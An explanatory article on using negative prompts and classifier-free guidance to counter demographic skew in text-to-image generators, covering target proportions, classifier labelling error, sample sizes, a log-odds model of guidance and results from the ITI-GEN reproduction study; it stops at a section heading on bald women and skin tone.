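# Using negative conditioning to reduce demographic bias in image generators

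## How text steers an image generator toward or away from something

Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" does not specify the person's gender, skin tone or age, and generators tend to fill in the same ones repeatedly. Negative conditioning is a group of techniques for countering that tendency during generation, without retraining the model. A user or provider describes the attribute that appears too often, and the software steers each new image away from it.

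In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran five neutral prompts per occupation, such as "a photo of a scientist" and "a headshot of a scientist", through four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of openly available image generators. Each version produced 100 images of scientists. Men appeared in 82% to 99% of them, depending on the version, while women hold 48% of the jobs in the closest US statistical category. That category is a loose match because it includes both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%), but even among physicists, only about 80% are men. The images of programmers (97–100% men) and firefighters (94–100%) were even more skewed, though men also hold most of those jobs in reality. The skew also appeared in jobs held mostly by women. For example, 82% of US social workers are women, but women appeared in only 22% of one version's social-worker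 images.

The dominant group for a neutral prompt is the one the model draws most often. Any group it draws less often counts as a minority group, whatever its share of the population. For example, women can be the minority group for "a photo of a social worker".

### From random noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. To train it, its developers add a known amount of random noise to real images and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. The training penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. The trained network can then estimate the noise at each position in a noisy image. This estimate, called the noise prediction and written e below, is an array of numbers with the same dimensions as the image.

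Generation repeats one small operation. In the notation of Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, each step takes the current noisy image, subtracts the noise prediction, adds a little fresh noise and passes the result on. Gupta and Brown used 30 such steps per image. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end, but this changes nothing in what follows.)

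The starting noise differs from run to run, so one prompt yields many different pictures. With a neutral prompt, this noise partly determines whether a man or a woman appears. A group's share can therefore be measured only across many runs, and a single image can't be "biased" in this sense.

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A common one is CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. The noise-predicting network takes in these numbers at every step, through layers that score how strongly each word relates to each patch of the image. Changing the prompt therefore changes the noise that the network predicts for the same noisy image. With the prompt "a photo of a scientist", the predicted noise includes whatever fits poorly with the training images that had similar captions. If most of those images showed men, a half-formed face will tend to become a man's.

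### The guidance formula

Following only the noise prediction for the prompt usually gives images that match the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, or guidance for short, which Ho and Salimans (2022) set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. An earlier method used a separate image classifier to push the image toward the desired label. Ho and Salimans removed the need for a classifier by training one network to predict noise both with and without a label, which they did by randomly removing the label from some training examples. In a text-to-image model, a blank prompt takes the place of the missing label. Papers also call it the null or unconditional prompt.

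At each step the software then computes two noise predictions for the same noisy image, one with the prompt and one with the blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = e(blank) + w × [e(prompt) − e(blank)]

The number w is the guidance scale. Take a single position in the array and suppose that e(blank) is 0.20 there and e(prompt) is 0.30. With w = 7.5, a common default, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well beyond either of the two predictions that went into it. With w = 1 it is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is simply e(prompt). Multiplying out the brackets shows why:

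guided prediction = w × e(prompt) − (w − 1) × e(blank)

At w = 1, the second term vanishes, so the blank prompt has no influence on the image. Above 1, the blank prompt's term is negative, which is why negative prompts work.

Papers define the guidance scale differently, so it helps to check which version a paper uses. Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) × e(prompt) − w × e(blank), which makes their w one less than the scale used here. Their 0 is 1 on this scale, and their 6.5 is 7.5. Hugging Face's *Guiders*, the reference page for the guidance options in a popular software library, lists both versions, with the one used here as the default. A setting copied from one version to the other will be off by one, which matters little at 7.5 but a good deal at 1.5.

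In probabilistic terms, if both noise predictions were exact, their difference would point toward images that an ideal classifier could more easily recognise as matching the prompt. Ho and Salimans note that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any classifier, so this interpretation is only a guide to intuition. They observed that a higher scale gives cleaner, more typical images with less variety among them.

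### Replacing the blank prompt

Writing "without" in a prompt is a poor way to keep something out of an image. Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, note that the prompt "a headshot of a person without glasses" makes glasses more likely. The text encoder carries the word "glasses" into the image despite the "without" before it.

A negative prompt gets round this by putting the unwanted content in the slot that guidance subtracts. The user writes "eyeglasses" in a separate field, and the software feeds that text to the network in place of the blank prompt:

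guided prediction = e(negative) + w × [e(prompt) − e(negative)]

Gallo Fernández and colleagues use exactly this form, at a scale of 7.5, to produce headshots without glasses. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same replacement in the 1 + w convention.

The single position in the array can also show how a negative prompt affects a person's apparent gender. Suppose the prediction there is 0.30 for the scientist prompt, 0.20 for the blank prompt and 0.35 for the text "man". The scientist prediction is then two-thirds of the way from the blank prediction to the "man" prediction. Ordinary guidance exaggerates that lean and returns 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95. Replacing the blank prompt with "man" as the negative prompt gives 0.35 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.35) = −0.025, which is on the opposite side of the blank prediction from "man". The numbers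 are invented, but they show how guidance can strengthen a lean that the prompt never mentioned, and how a negative prompt can reverse it.

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) accurately describes negative prompting as recombining two predictions rather than subtracting words. If the prompt is "a photo of a scientist" and the negative prompt is "man", the formula doesn't check whether a man is in the picture, so the negative prompt is not a ban. The formula also can't isolate gender. The two predictions differ in other ways too, such as the lab coat and the bench, and guidance exaggerates all of these differences.

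A negative prompt also works only when guidance is on. At w = 1 the formula reduces to e(prompt), whatever the negative text, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* says that the software ignores a negative prompt when guidance is off. Some newer models may have no place for a negative prompt even with guidance on. Many recent generators use flow matching, a variant in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. The arithmetic of guidance still applies to them. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* page describes one such model, with a recommended scale of 7.0 for most of its 48 steps. But in that model, the prediction that guidance subtracts comes from a separate network whose text input features are all zeros. This leaves no obvious place for a negative text, so anyone planning to use one should first check what their model feeds into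 that branch.

### A separate push

The literature contains another form of negative conditioning, which keeps the blank prompt and subtracts a further term:

guided prediction = e(blank) + w × [e(prompt) − e(blank)] − s × [e(negative) − e(blank)]

The first part is ordinary guidance. The last term pushes away from the unwanted content, measured relative to the blank prompt, with its own strength s.

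A negative prompt is equivalent to a separate push whose strength is set by the guidance scale. Setting s = w − 1 in the longer formula cancels the blank terms and leaves w × e(prompt) − (w − 1) × e(negative), which is the negative-prompt formula multiplied out. At w = 7.5 the push is 6.5, and a user who wants a gentler one has to lower the scale and accept a looser match to the prompt. In the separate form the user can choose s freely, even at w = 1, and can vary it from step to step, but each step needs three noise predictions instead of the usual two.

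The form a paper uses therefore affects how widely its results apply. A finding about "negative prompts at scale 7.5" was measured under a strong push and may not hold for a weak one.

### Where the idea came from

The technique grew out of research on combining concepts, which included gender among its early examples. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) used models that assign each image a number, called its energy, that is low when the image shows a given concept. They added energies to combine concepts and subtracted a concept's energy to exclude it. With models trained on celebrity photographs, combining "smiling" with "not male" produced images of smiling women. In tests on simple computer-drawn scenes, a model conditioned only on an object's position produced a particular colour about 20% of the time, and adding the negation of that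 colour reduced this to about 10%.

Du and colleagues found that subtracting a concept with nothing else in the formula produced chaotic textures, which technically satisfy "not male" but are useless. They therefore always paired the negated concept with a positive one. Even with this pairing, the result depends on which alternatives the model has learned. "Not male" produced women because the gender label on the photographs had only two values. "Not young" or "not light-skinned" leaves many more possibilities.

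Liu and colleagues adapted the operation to diffusion models by using the noise prediction in place of the slope of the energy. Their formula is the separate push with s equal to w, or e(blank) + w × [e(prompt) − e(negative)]. It differs from the negative prompt only in starting from the blank prediction instead of the negative one. They too tried "not male" on faces. An older method they used for comparison sometimes drew men anyway, while the examples they show of their own method match the requested attributes. Across all their face tests, though, their method's scores were only comparable with those of the best alternative.

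The developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 added a negative prompt box to their popular free interface for Stable Diffusion before the end of 2022. On the project's explanatory page, the developer says they believe nobody had used the method before. It took only a small code change to pass the user's text to the model in place of an empty string, and this requires no extra computation. Users adopted the box mainly to remove deformities such as extra limbs, and only later applied it to demographic bias.

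### Drawn too rarely, or drawn badly

Bias in image generators can mean that a group appears too rarely, as women do among the scientists above, or that it appears in demeaning or stereotyped ways, such as in servile roles, in sexualised clothing, or with the same few props each time. A generator can have either fault without the other. It might draw few women as surgeons but draw them respectably, or draw many women in laboratories but show most of them handing equipment to a man.

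Head counts measure only the first fault. Gupta and Brown's "stereotype score" is the distance between men's share of the images and 50%, so a model that drew 50 men and 50 women would score a perfect zero even if every woman were an assistant. They also use a face classifier, DeepFace, that labels each image "man" or "woman" from appearance alone, so the count can't represent anyone who fits neither label. Finding the second fault requires looking at what the people in the images wear, what they are doing and who seems to be in charge. Steering away from "man" may well produce more women, but their clothes and roles still come from the same training data.

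## Choosing target proportions and measuring the starting point

Counting the people in a model's images shows a skew only when the counts are compared with a reference. In Gupta and Brown's data, the three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew women in 12% to 20% of their images of pilots, while women hold 9% of US pilot jobs. These models would have to be steered toward women to reach equal shares, but toward men to match the workforce. Anyone planning a correction therefore has to choose target shares and then measure how far the model is from them.

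### Which shares to aim for

Equal shares, or demographic parity, are a common target. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) uses them in a steering method that suppresses one gender while promoting the other. The best argument for equal shares is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to favour any group. They also need no statistics, so they work for prompts such as "a smiling person" that no labour survey covers. Their weakness is that they depend on how the groups are defined. Each racial group gets 25% if there are four categories, but 12.5% if there are eight.

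Workforce or population statistics offer a target grounded in fact. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), cites user studies in which images shifted viewers' beliefs about who does a job. Those beliefs come partly from pictures, and pictures that match the real shares at least don't mislead. Models rarely match them by default. In a 2023 audit that the survey cites, Naik and Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 points of US workforce figures. But a target based on these figures reproduces existing inequality, and the figures can be hard to match to a prompt. Women are about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, so the right figure for "a cleaner" depends on which job the prompt means. Gupta and Brown settled on a weighted average of 46%.

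A third option is to use the demographic shares in the training data as the target. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows this as an alternative to equal shares. The training shares are most useful for diagnosis, because comparing them with the model's output shows how much bias the model added. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which women made up 25% of the training images for "engineer" but about 10% of the generated ones. A 25% target would undo that amplification without taking a position on how many engineers ought to be women. It seems weak as a final goal, though, because nobody chose that share; it is an accident of which images were scraped from the web.

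Users can also set their own shares. A hospital making posters for one city, for example, knows its audience better than the developer of a general-purpose model does. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) retrained a model to draw 75% younger and 25% older people, arguing that views of fairness vary with the issue and the context. *FairGen* (2025) likewise doesn't define a fair distribution, but offers a way to reach whichever one the user picks. The risk is that some users will pick one that excludes certain groups.

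Friedrich and colleagues go further, suggesting that deliberately showing a group more often than its real share for a time, for example in advertising, can draw attention to discrimination against it. They also mention reducing an over-represented group gradually, so that the public gets used to new proportions. They don't argue for any particular share, and their case depends on how viewers would respond, which they did not test.

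For a general tool given a neutral prompt with no stated purpose, equal shares are probably the most defensible default. Workforce figures suit pictures meant to inform people about a job. Whoever sets the target should also state how far results may deviate from it. Smith and colleagues found that in much of the literature, researchers measure the distance from an ideal without setting a pass mark, and that many automated audits adopt equal shares without justifying them. Writing down the target and tolerance before generating any images prevents a developer from later choosing whichever reference makes the model look best.

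### A test of user-declared targets

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that requires the user to choose target proportions before it generates images. The user can ask for equal shares, regional or worldwide statistics, or custom shares. If the user asks for statistics, the language model GPT-4o supplies group shares for the occupation, with sources and a confidence estimate. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among the prompts in the target proportions, so a group with a 20% target gets 10 of 50 images. The method uses no negative conditioning, but it shows how the target can be made an explicit setting.

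Some prompts have no suitable statistics. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis reject arrest records as a target because these partly reflect policing patterns. In such cases the system targets equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

The main experiment covered 30 occupations (ten each of high, moderate and low prestige) and six other prompts. For each occupation, Nizam and Davis generated 50 images from the original prompt and 50 under each of three targets: equal, moderately skewed and extremely skewed. With the original prompts, the two darkest skin types made up under 2% of the images for high-prestige jobs and over 48% for low-prestige ones. Under the equal target, their share in the high-prestige jobs rose to 30%. A score based on the squared gaps between actual and target shares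 fell by 77% on average.

Nizam and Davis used racial categories for the targets and prompts about occupations, because labour statistics do, but they measured the results by skin tone. They accept that hitting a racial target doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones. They claim only that changing the target moves the measured skin tones in a predictable direction.

It is worth measuring again after any correction, because a correction can make the imbalance worse. In Nizam and Davis's comparison, two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, left the images further from equal shares than no correction did, because they produced mostly dark-skinned people for every kind of job. The researchers attribute this to captions that mention dark skin more often than light skin, so that asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little.

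### Generating and sorting the images

The wording of the prompt has to stay fixed, because small changes to it can substantially change the measured proportions. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images. Women appeared in 22.6% of the images for "a photo with the face of one person" and in 54.8% for "a photo with the face of a person". A measured share therefore applies only to the wording that produced it. Reporting separate results for several prompt templates shows how much the share depends on the wording.

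Each image also needs a seed, the number that determines its starting noise. Recording the seeds and reusing them after the correction pairs each steered image with an unsteered one from the same starting noise, which makes the change easier to detect. Within a single measurement, it is better to use many different seeds. Gupta and Brown's 100 images per occupation came from 20 seeds, each used with five templates. If the same starting noise tends to produce a man with all five templates, those 100 images provide less information than 100 with separate seeds. The guidance scale, number of steps and resolution should stay the same throughout.

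The next step is to check that each image shows a person. Friedrich and colleagues had trouble with the prompt "a photo of the face of a dishwasher", and when they searched the training data for that phrase, they mainly found kitchen appliances. Kim and colleagues run a person detector, YOLO, before labelling gender. If an image shows several faces, Shen and colleagues count only the largest. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias, repeats the labelling when the software returns "unknown" and discards the image if the software keeps failing. Discarding images can distort each group's measured share if the software fails more often on some groups, so the results should include the number discarded.

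A person or a classifier then assigns each remaining image to a group. Human labelling is slow, but labelling a sample by hand is the only direct way to check the classifier. The sample must be large enough to estimate their rate of agreement precisely. In Gupta and Brown, one author checked 50 images and agreed with the software on 48, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 87% to 99%.

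### What FairFace and CLIP labels can show

FairFace is a classifier trained on face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. CLIP can do the same job without being trained specifically for it, by comparing an image with short texts and picking the closest match. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested both on 1,832 generated faces, along with DeepFace, the tool Gupta and Brown used.

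| Classifier | Correct on gender | Correct on race | No usable race label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.7% | 95.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP | 99.9% | 95.3% | 0% |
| DeepFace | 92.7% | 87.7% | 7.5% |

These figures probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy. The "correct" label came from the prompt, for instance "a group of three Black women", and a model given such a prompt is likely to draw faces that clearly fit the category. Neutral prompts can produce more ambiguous faces.

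Even a perfect score would only describe appearance, and a two-way gender label leaves some people out. Race is even harder to measure. Nizam and Davis point out that racial categories are social, vary with context and can't be read reliably from a face, so they measured skin tone instead. But skin tone estimates change with the lighting.

Researchers often merge or drop racial categories that classifiers confuse. Shen and colleagues reduced FairFace's seven categories to four, one of which combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people. A model that drew only White people within that category would get the same score as one that drew all three groups. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people out of their categories.

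### How labelling errors change the measured share

Teo and colleagues give a formula for the effect of labelling errors. Let p be the true share of women, a the fraction of women whom the classifier labels correctly, and b the fraction of men whom it labels correctly. On average:

measured share of women = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose that 10% of the people are women and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both genders. It finds 9.5 of every 10 women but also labels 4.5 of the 90 men as women, so the measured share is 14%. Errors of this kind make a skewed model look more balanced than it is. If a and b are known, the formula can run in reverse:

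p = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10% again. Teo and colleagues tried the correction on faces from an older generator, StyleGAN2. Women made up 64.2% of the faces. A classifier with about 97% average accuracy measured 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. Some improvements reported in earlier papers were smaller than the error the correction removed. For CLIP's gender labels on Stable Diffusion images, the error was under 2 points, much less than the effect of rewording the prompt.

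Errors matter more with a weaker classifier, especially if they fall mainly on one group. DeepFace got gender wrong for 7.3% of the faces in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test. It labelled nearly all of Gupta and Brown's programmers as men, so it must rarely have mistaken men for women there. If nearly all of its errors fall on women, it labels about one woman in seven as a man. Gupta and Brown report that 57.6% of the people in their images of ten historically female occupations were men. Correcting for that error rate would lower the figure to about 50%. This is a rough worst case, because the two sets of images came from different generators. The skew among scientists and programmers is far too large for the same correction to remove.

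A correction can also make the classifier mislabel images. Shen and colleagues found that retraining the image-generating network itself sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. Someone therefore needs to check a sample by eye after steering as well as before.

### Turning the count into a score

Suppose 90 of 100 images show men and 10 show women, and the target is equal shares. The simplest score is the distance from parity, which is 40 percentage points. Shen and colleagues use the pairwise gap, the difference between two groups' shares averaged over all pairs of groups. Here there is only one pair, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

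Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a whole set of shares with a target set. For each group, it multiplies the actual share by the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the target share, and then adds up the results:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

With two groups and an equal target, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which occurs when a model generates images of only one group.

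| Split | Distance from parity | Pairwise gap | Sum of squared gaps | Divergence from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 50 points | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.693 nats |
| 90/10 | 40 points | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.368 nats |
| 60/40 | 10 points | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.020 nats |
| 50/50 | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 nats |

The choice of score affects how large an improvement appears. Moving from a 90/10 split to 60/40 reduces the distance from parity by 75% but the divergence by about 95%. Similarly, the 77% fall in Nizam and Davis's squared score corresponds to roughly a halving of the underlying gaps.

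Pairwise gaps are also hard to compare across attributes, because the maximum gap falls as the number of groups rises, from 1 for two groups to 0.5 for four. Shen and colleagues' starting model had a gap of 0.67 for gender (two groups) and 0.42 for race (four groups). The race gap is much closer to its maximum, even though it is the smaller number.

### How many images are enough

A finite set of images gives only an estimate of the model's share. For n independent images and a true share p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is 50%. The margins below are for shares near 50%, where a successful correction should end up.

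| Protocol | Images per prompt or occupation | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nizam and Davis | 50 | ±14 points |
| Shen and colleagues, for gender | 60 | ±13 points |
| Gupta and Brown | 100 | ±10 points |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 250 | ±6 points |
| Needed for a ±4 margin | about 600 | ±4 points |

A hundred images are enough to show that a model draws far too many male programmers, but not that a correction has reached parity. Of Gupta and Brown's 80 combinations of model and occupation, 16 fell within 9.8 points of an even split, and they treat those results as only indicative.

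Friedrich and colleagues count an occupation as fair if women make up between 46% and 54% of its images. Stating a tolerance is good practice, but 250 images per occupation are too few for one this narrow. A perfectly balanced model would fall outside the band about one time in five by chance, and a model whose true share of women was 56% would fall inside it more than a quarter of the time. The band works better for summarizing results across many occupations than for judging any single one.

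### Why averages can hide a skew

Suppose women make up 90% of the nurses a model draws and 10% of the firefighters. The average share of women across the two occupations is 50%, although each is 40 points from parity. Friedrich and colleagues found the same problem across more than 150 occupations, where strong skews in opposite directions cancelled out and put the overall average within the range they counted as fair. They therefore reported male-leaning and female-leaning occupations separately.

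In Gupta and Brown's figures, the same effect can look like progress. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, men's share of all images fell from 77.0% to 70.1%. But the distance from parity, calculated for each occupation and then averaged, barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points. The newer model generated more women in historically female jobs and even fewer in some historically male ones, such as pilot.

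Averaging the distances from 50% instead of the shares prevents this cancellation, but it also stops chance differences from cancelling, which is a smaller problem. With 100 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 4 points from 50%, so a corrected model that scores 4 may have no skew left to remove.

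## Pushing away from the dominant group with a negative prompt

The simplest correction applies one negative prompt to every image. For a model that draws mostly men as scientists, the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of images from "a photo of a scientist" with an empty negative prompt, record the seeds, and count the men and women.
2. Enter the dominant attribute, "man", as the negative prompt. Leave the main prompt, the guidance scale and the number of steps unchanged.
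3. Generate a second batch from the same seeds.
4. Count again, and compare the result with the target as well as with the first batch.

A single negative prompt can replace one skew with the opposite one, so the most important check is how the results compare with the target, not just whether they include more women.

The choice of negative text involves a trade-off between isolating gender and preserving the rest of the prompt. "A photo of a male scientist" differs from the main prompt only in gender, so it isolates that attribute well. But guidance exaggerates only the differences between the two texts, and both describe a scientist, so the laboratory may fade from the picture. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (Desai and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes the extreme case: if both texts match an image equally well according to the model, guidance stops making the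 image fit the prompt. Using only the word "man" avoids this, but it also pushes the image away from everything else the model associates with men.

### Why "without" fails in the main prompt

Putting the exclusion in the main prompt can backfire, as the earlier "without glasses" example showed. In *Fair Queue*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) measured how often such prompts work by generating 500 headshots per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each prompt asked either for an attribute or for its absence, and they checked whether each image matched the request.

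| Attribute | Correct when the prompt asks for it | Correct when the prompt asks for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Pale skin | 91.3% | 7.8% |
| Moustache | 90.4% | 13.6% |
| Grey hair | 97.2% | 22.4% |
| Chubby | 98.2% | 30.4% |
| Smiling | 98.2% | 97.8% |

Asking for a person without glasses can work worse than not mentioning glasses. *ITI-GEN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the neutral prompt "a headshot of a person" produces glasses in about 8% of images. Asking for a person without glasses raised that to nearly 98%.

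Teo and colleagues attribute such failures to "linguistic ambiguity", but "without eyeglasses" isn't ambiguous to a human reader. More likely, the failures occur because captions usually describe what a picture contains, so few training captions mention eyeglasses when the face has none. Why "without smiling" works is unclear. Prompts that name an opposite also work. "Female" produced the correct result 99.2% of the time and "old" 98.4%.

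The problem persisted in Stable Diffusion 3. Teo and colleagues gave it the same pairs of prompts, half asking for glasses and half asking for none, and measured how far the resulting shares were from an even split. With two classes, this score runs from 0 to about 0.71. The score for eyeglasses was 0.670, meaning about 97% of all the images showed glasses, including at least 94% of those meant to have none. This was no better than version 1.4. For pale skin, the score was 0.580, or about 91% of images in one class.

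More recent models still have trouble with negation. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with their positive counterparts and scores how much the negation changes the image. Models with downloadable weights scored below 0.038. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09, which is still low. Depending on the model, the unwanted item appeared under both prompts in 8–19% of pairs and was only partly suppressed in another 9–25%. In most of the other pairs, the item was too faint to label.

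A negative prompt is therefore most useful when the unwanted attribute has no convenient opposite. This is true of glasses, and of a skew toward White people, where naming an alternative would mean choosing one particular group. For gender, "a photo of a female scientist" already works almost every time, but it produces only women. A negative prompt would improve on this if it produced a mixture, which depends on the arithmetic of guidance.

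### A rule for two groups

Desai and Vasconcelos explain negative prompting in terms of probabilities. A noise prediction corresponds to the direction in which an image becomes less probable given the text. Adding noise predictions therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and subtracting them corresponds to dividing. The usual negative-prompt formula multiplies out to w × e(prompt) + (1 − w) × e(negative), so in the ideal case:

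guided probability of an image ∝ p(image given the prompt)^w × p(image given the negative prompt)^(1 − w)

Now suppose that every image shows either a man or a woman and that the images differ in nothing else. The odds of getting a man (the share of men divided by the share of women) then follow the same formula. Taking logarithms gives a simple rule:

guided log-odds = w × log-odds(prompt) + (1 − w) × log-odds(negative prompt)

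If p is the share of men, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero for an even split, positive if men are the majority and negative if women are.

Take a prompt that gives 90% men on its own, so that its log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20, and set w to 7.5. Suppose also that the blank prompt gives 45% men, with log-odds of −0.20. Ordinary guidance then produces:

7.5 × 2.20 − 6.5 × (−0.20) = 17.8

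Log-odds of 17.8 mean about 50 million men for every woman. The prediction for the blank prompt slightly favors women, and guidance subtracts that prediction, which increases the men's majority.

Replace the blank prompt with "man", and suppose that this text gives 98% men, with log-odds of 3.89:

7.5 × 2.20 − 6.5 × 3.89 = −8.8

The negative prompt turned a group of almost all men into a group of almost all women, with about one man in 6,800 images.

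The split is even when the two terms cancel. This requires the negative prompt's log-odds to be 7.5 × 2.20 / 6.5, or 2.54, which means a prompt that produces about 92.7% men. The table shows how small the margin for error is.

| Men given the negative text alone | Men in the guided images |
|---|---|
| 45% (blank prompt) | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 91% | 81% |
| 92% | 65% |
| about 92.7% | 50% |
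| 94% | 20% |
| 95% | 7% |
| 98% ("man") | about 0.01% |

To get between 40% and 60% men, the user would need a negative text that gives between 92.2% and 93.1% men, which is too narrow a range for anyone to hit by choosing words.

The right negative prompt would also differ from one occupation to the next. With "man" as the negative prompt, the rule predicts almost no men for an occupation that starts at 90% men, 68% for one that starts at 97%, and over 99.9% for one that starts at 99%. A provider who applied the same negative prompt to every occupation would reverse the moderate skews and leave the most extreme ones in place. The average over all occupations might still look balanced.

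The rule uses the shares that each text gives at w = 1. Most published counts come from images generated at higher scales, so they already include the effect of guidance and can't be used directly in the formula.

### How far to trust the rule

Real samplers follow this rule only loosely. The rule describes finished images, but guidance acts on noisy ones, and combining the predictions at each noise level doesn't produce exactly the distribution in the formula. The networks' predictions are also imperfect, especially when a scale of 7.5 pushes images far outside the training data. Pictures of male and female scientists also differ in much more than gender.

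Desai and Vasconcelos show that results also vary with the seed. For the prompt "an airplane standing on the runway", a negative prompt like "flying" corrected the image from one seed but failed with another. Such variation probably makes real outcomes less extreme than one man in 6,800.

Their paper also gives a reason not to assume that moving away from "man" means moving toward "woman". They ran guidance in reverse to see what a model generates as the opposite of a prompt. When the prompt described a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, Stable Diffusion produced a house with a garden. In the scientist example, the main prompt keeps a person in the picture, but nothing in the formula requires that person to belong to a particular group.

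The rule predicts that a fixed push tends to invert a skew instead of balancing it, and this qualitative prediction is the part most likely to hold despite these complications. The formula multiplies both log-odds by large numbers, so most combinations end up near 0% or 100%. Steering different images in different directions, which the next section covers, is an easier way to get a balanced set.

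### What the ITI-GEN reproduction tested

The most detailed published figures on negative prompts and group balance come from a study of a different method, ITI-GEN. Zhang and colleagues designed it to generate equal numbers of images for each category, such as men and women, so the set is balanced if every image shows the requested category.

For each category, ITI-GEN learns three tokens, which act like invented words, from a few dozen reference photographs and adds them to the end of the prompt. Training adjusts the tokens until, in CLIP's numerical representation, the difference between the "man" and "woman" prompts points in the same direction as the difference between the average photographs of men and women. A second penalty keeps the new prompt close in meaning to the original. The image generator doesn't change, and training takes about five minutes per attribute.

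Gallo Fernández and colleagues repeated these experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the prompt "a headshot of a person". They compared ITI-GEN with two simpler methods, stating each category in the prompt, including phrases such as "with no eyeglasses", and moving the unwanted features to the negative prompt. They generated 104 images for every combination of categories, labelled them with CLIP and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which is 0 when the shares are equal.

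| Attributes combined | Categories in the prompt | With negative prompts | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.051 |
| Gender, age and eyeglasses | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 0.379 |
| Gender, age, eyeglasses and smiling | 0.033 | 0.0003 | 0.356 |

Four two-way attributes make 16 combinations, so the last row covers 1,664 images and its worst possible score is ln 16, or 2.77. Negative prompts spread the images almost perfectly evenly over all 16 combinations. ITI-GEN did much worse. Gallo Fernández and colleagues observed that the old and young people it generated looked nearly the same and that many people who should have worn glasses had none.

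The original ITI-GEN paper reported 0.094 for the same four attributes, and 0.476 for putting the categories in the prompt. The Amsterdam team couldn't rerun the original scoring because the script needed a list of classes that the paper didn't specify, so the gap between the two studies' results may partly reflect different prompts and labels. But Teo and colleagues also found that ITI-GEN's images were less balanced with four attributes than with two (0.190 against 0.039 on their score), which supports the reproduction's finding that the method works poorly with many attributes at once.

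In the gender-and-age row, the scores with and without negative prompts are identical to six decimal places, which suggests that the two methods produced the same images. Both gender and age have categories with their own names ("woman", "old"), so there was probably nothing to put in the negative prompt. If so, the study used negative prompts for features such as glasses and ordinary wording for gender. The impressive 0.0003 result is then good evidence about negation but little evidence about using "man" as a negative prompt.

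The results for single attributes are consistent with this interpretation. The researchers tested 40 attributes from CelebA, a face dataset, with 208 images each. Adding negative prompts brought the shares closer to equal for 27 attributes and made no difference for 7, including gender, age and smiling. For eyeglasses, the divergence fell from 0.388 to zero. A score of 0.388 corresponds to 189 images with glasses and 19 without, even though half of the prompts had asked for no glasses.

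Negative prompts gave worse results for the other six attributes, most of them vague ones such as "attractive" or "oval face". The most striking failure was "No Beard", which got the maximum score of 0.693 because every image ended up in the same class. Gallo Fernández and colleagues don't explain why, but the attribute's name is itself a negation, so the image generator, the CLIP labels or both may have mishandled it. This kind of score also compares only the totals, so a method that drew a beard whenever the user asked for none, and no beard whenever the user asked for one, could still get a perfect zero.

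### Bald women and skin tone

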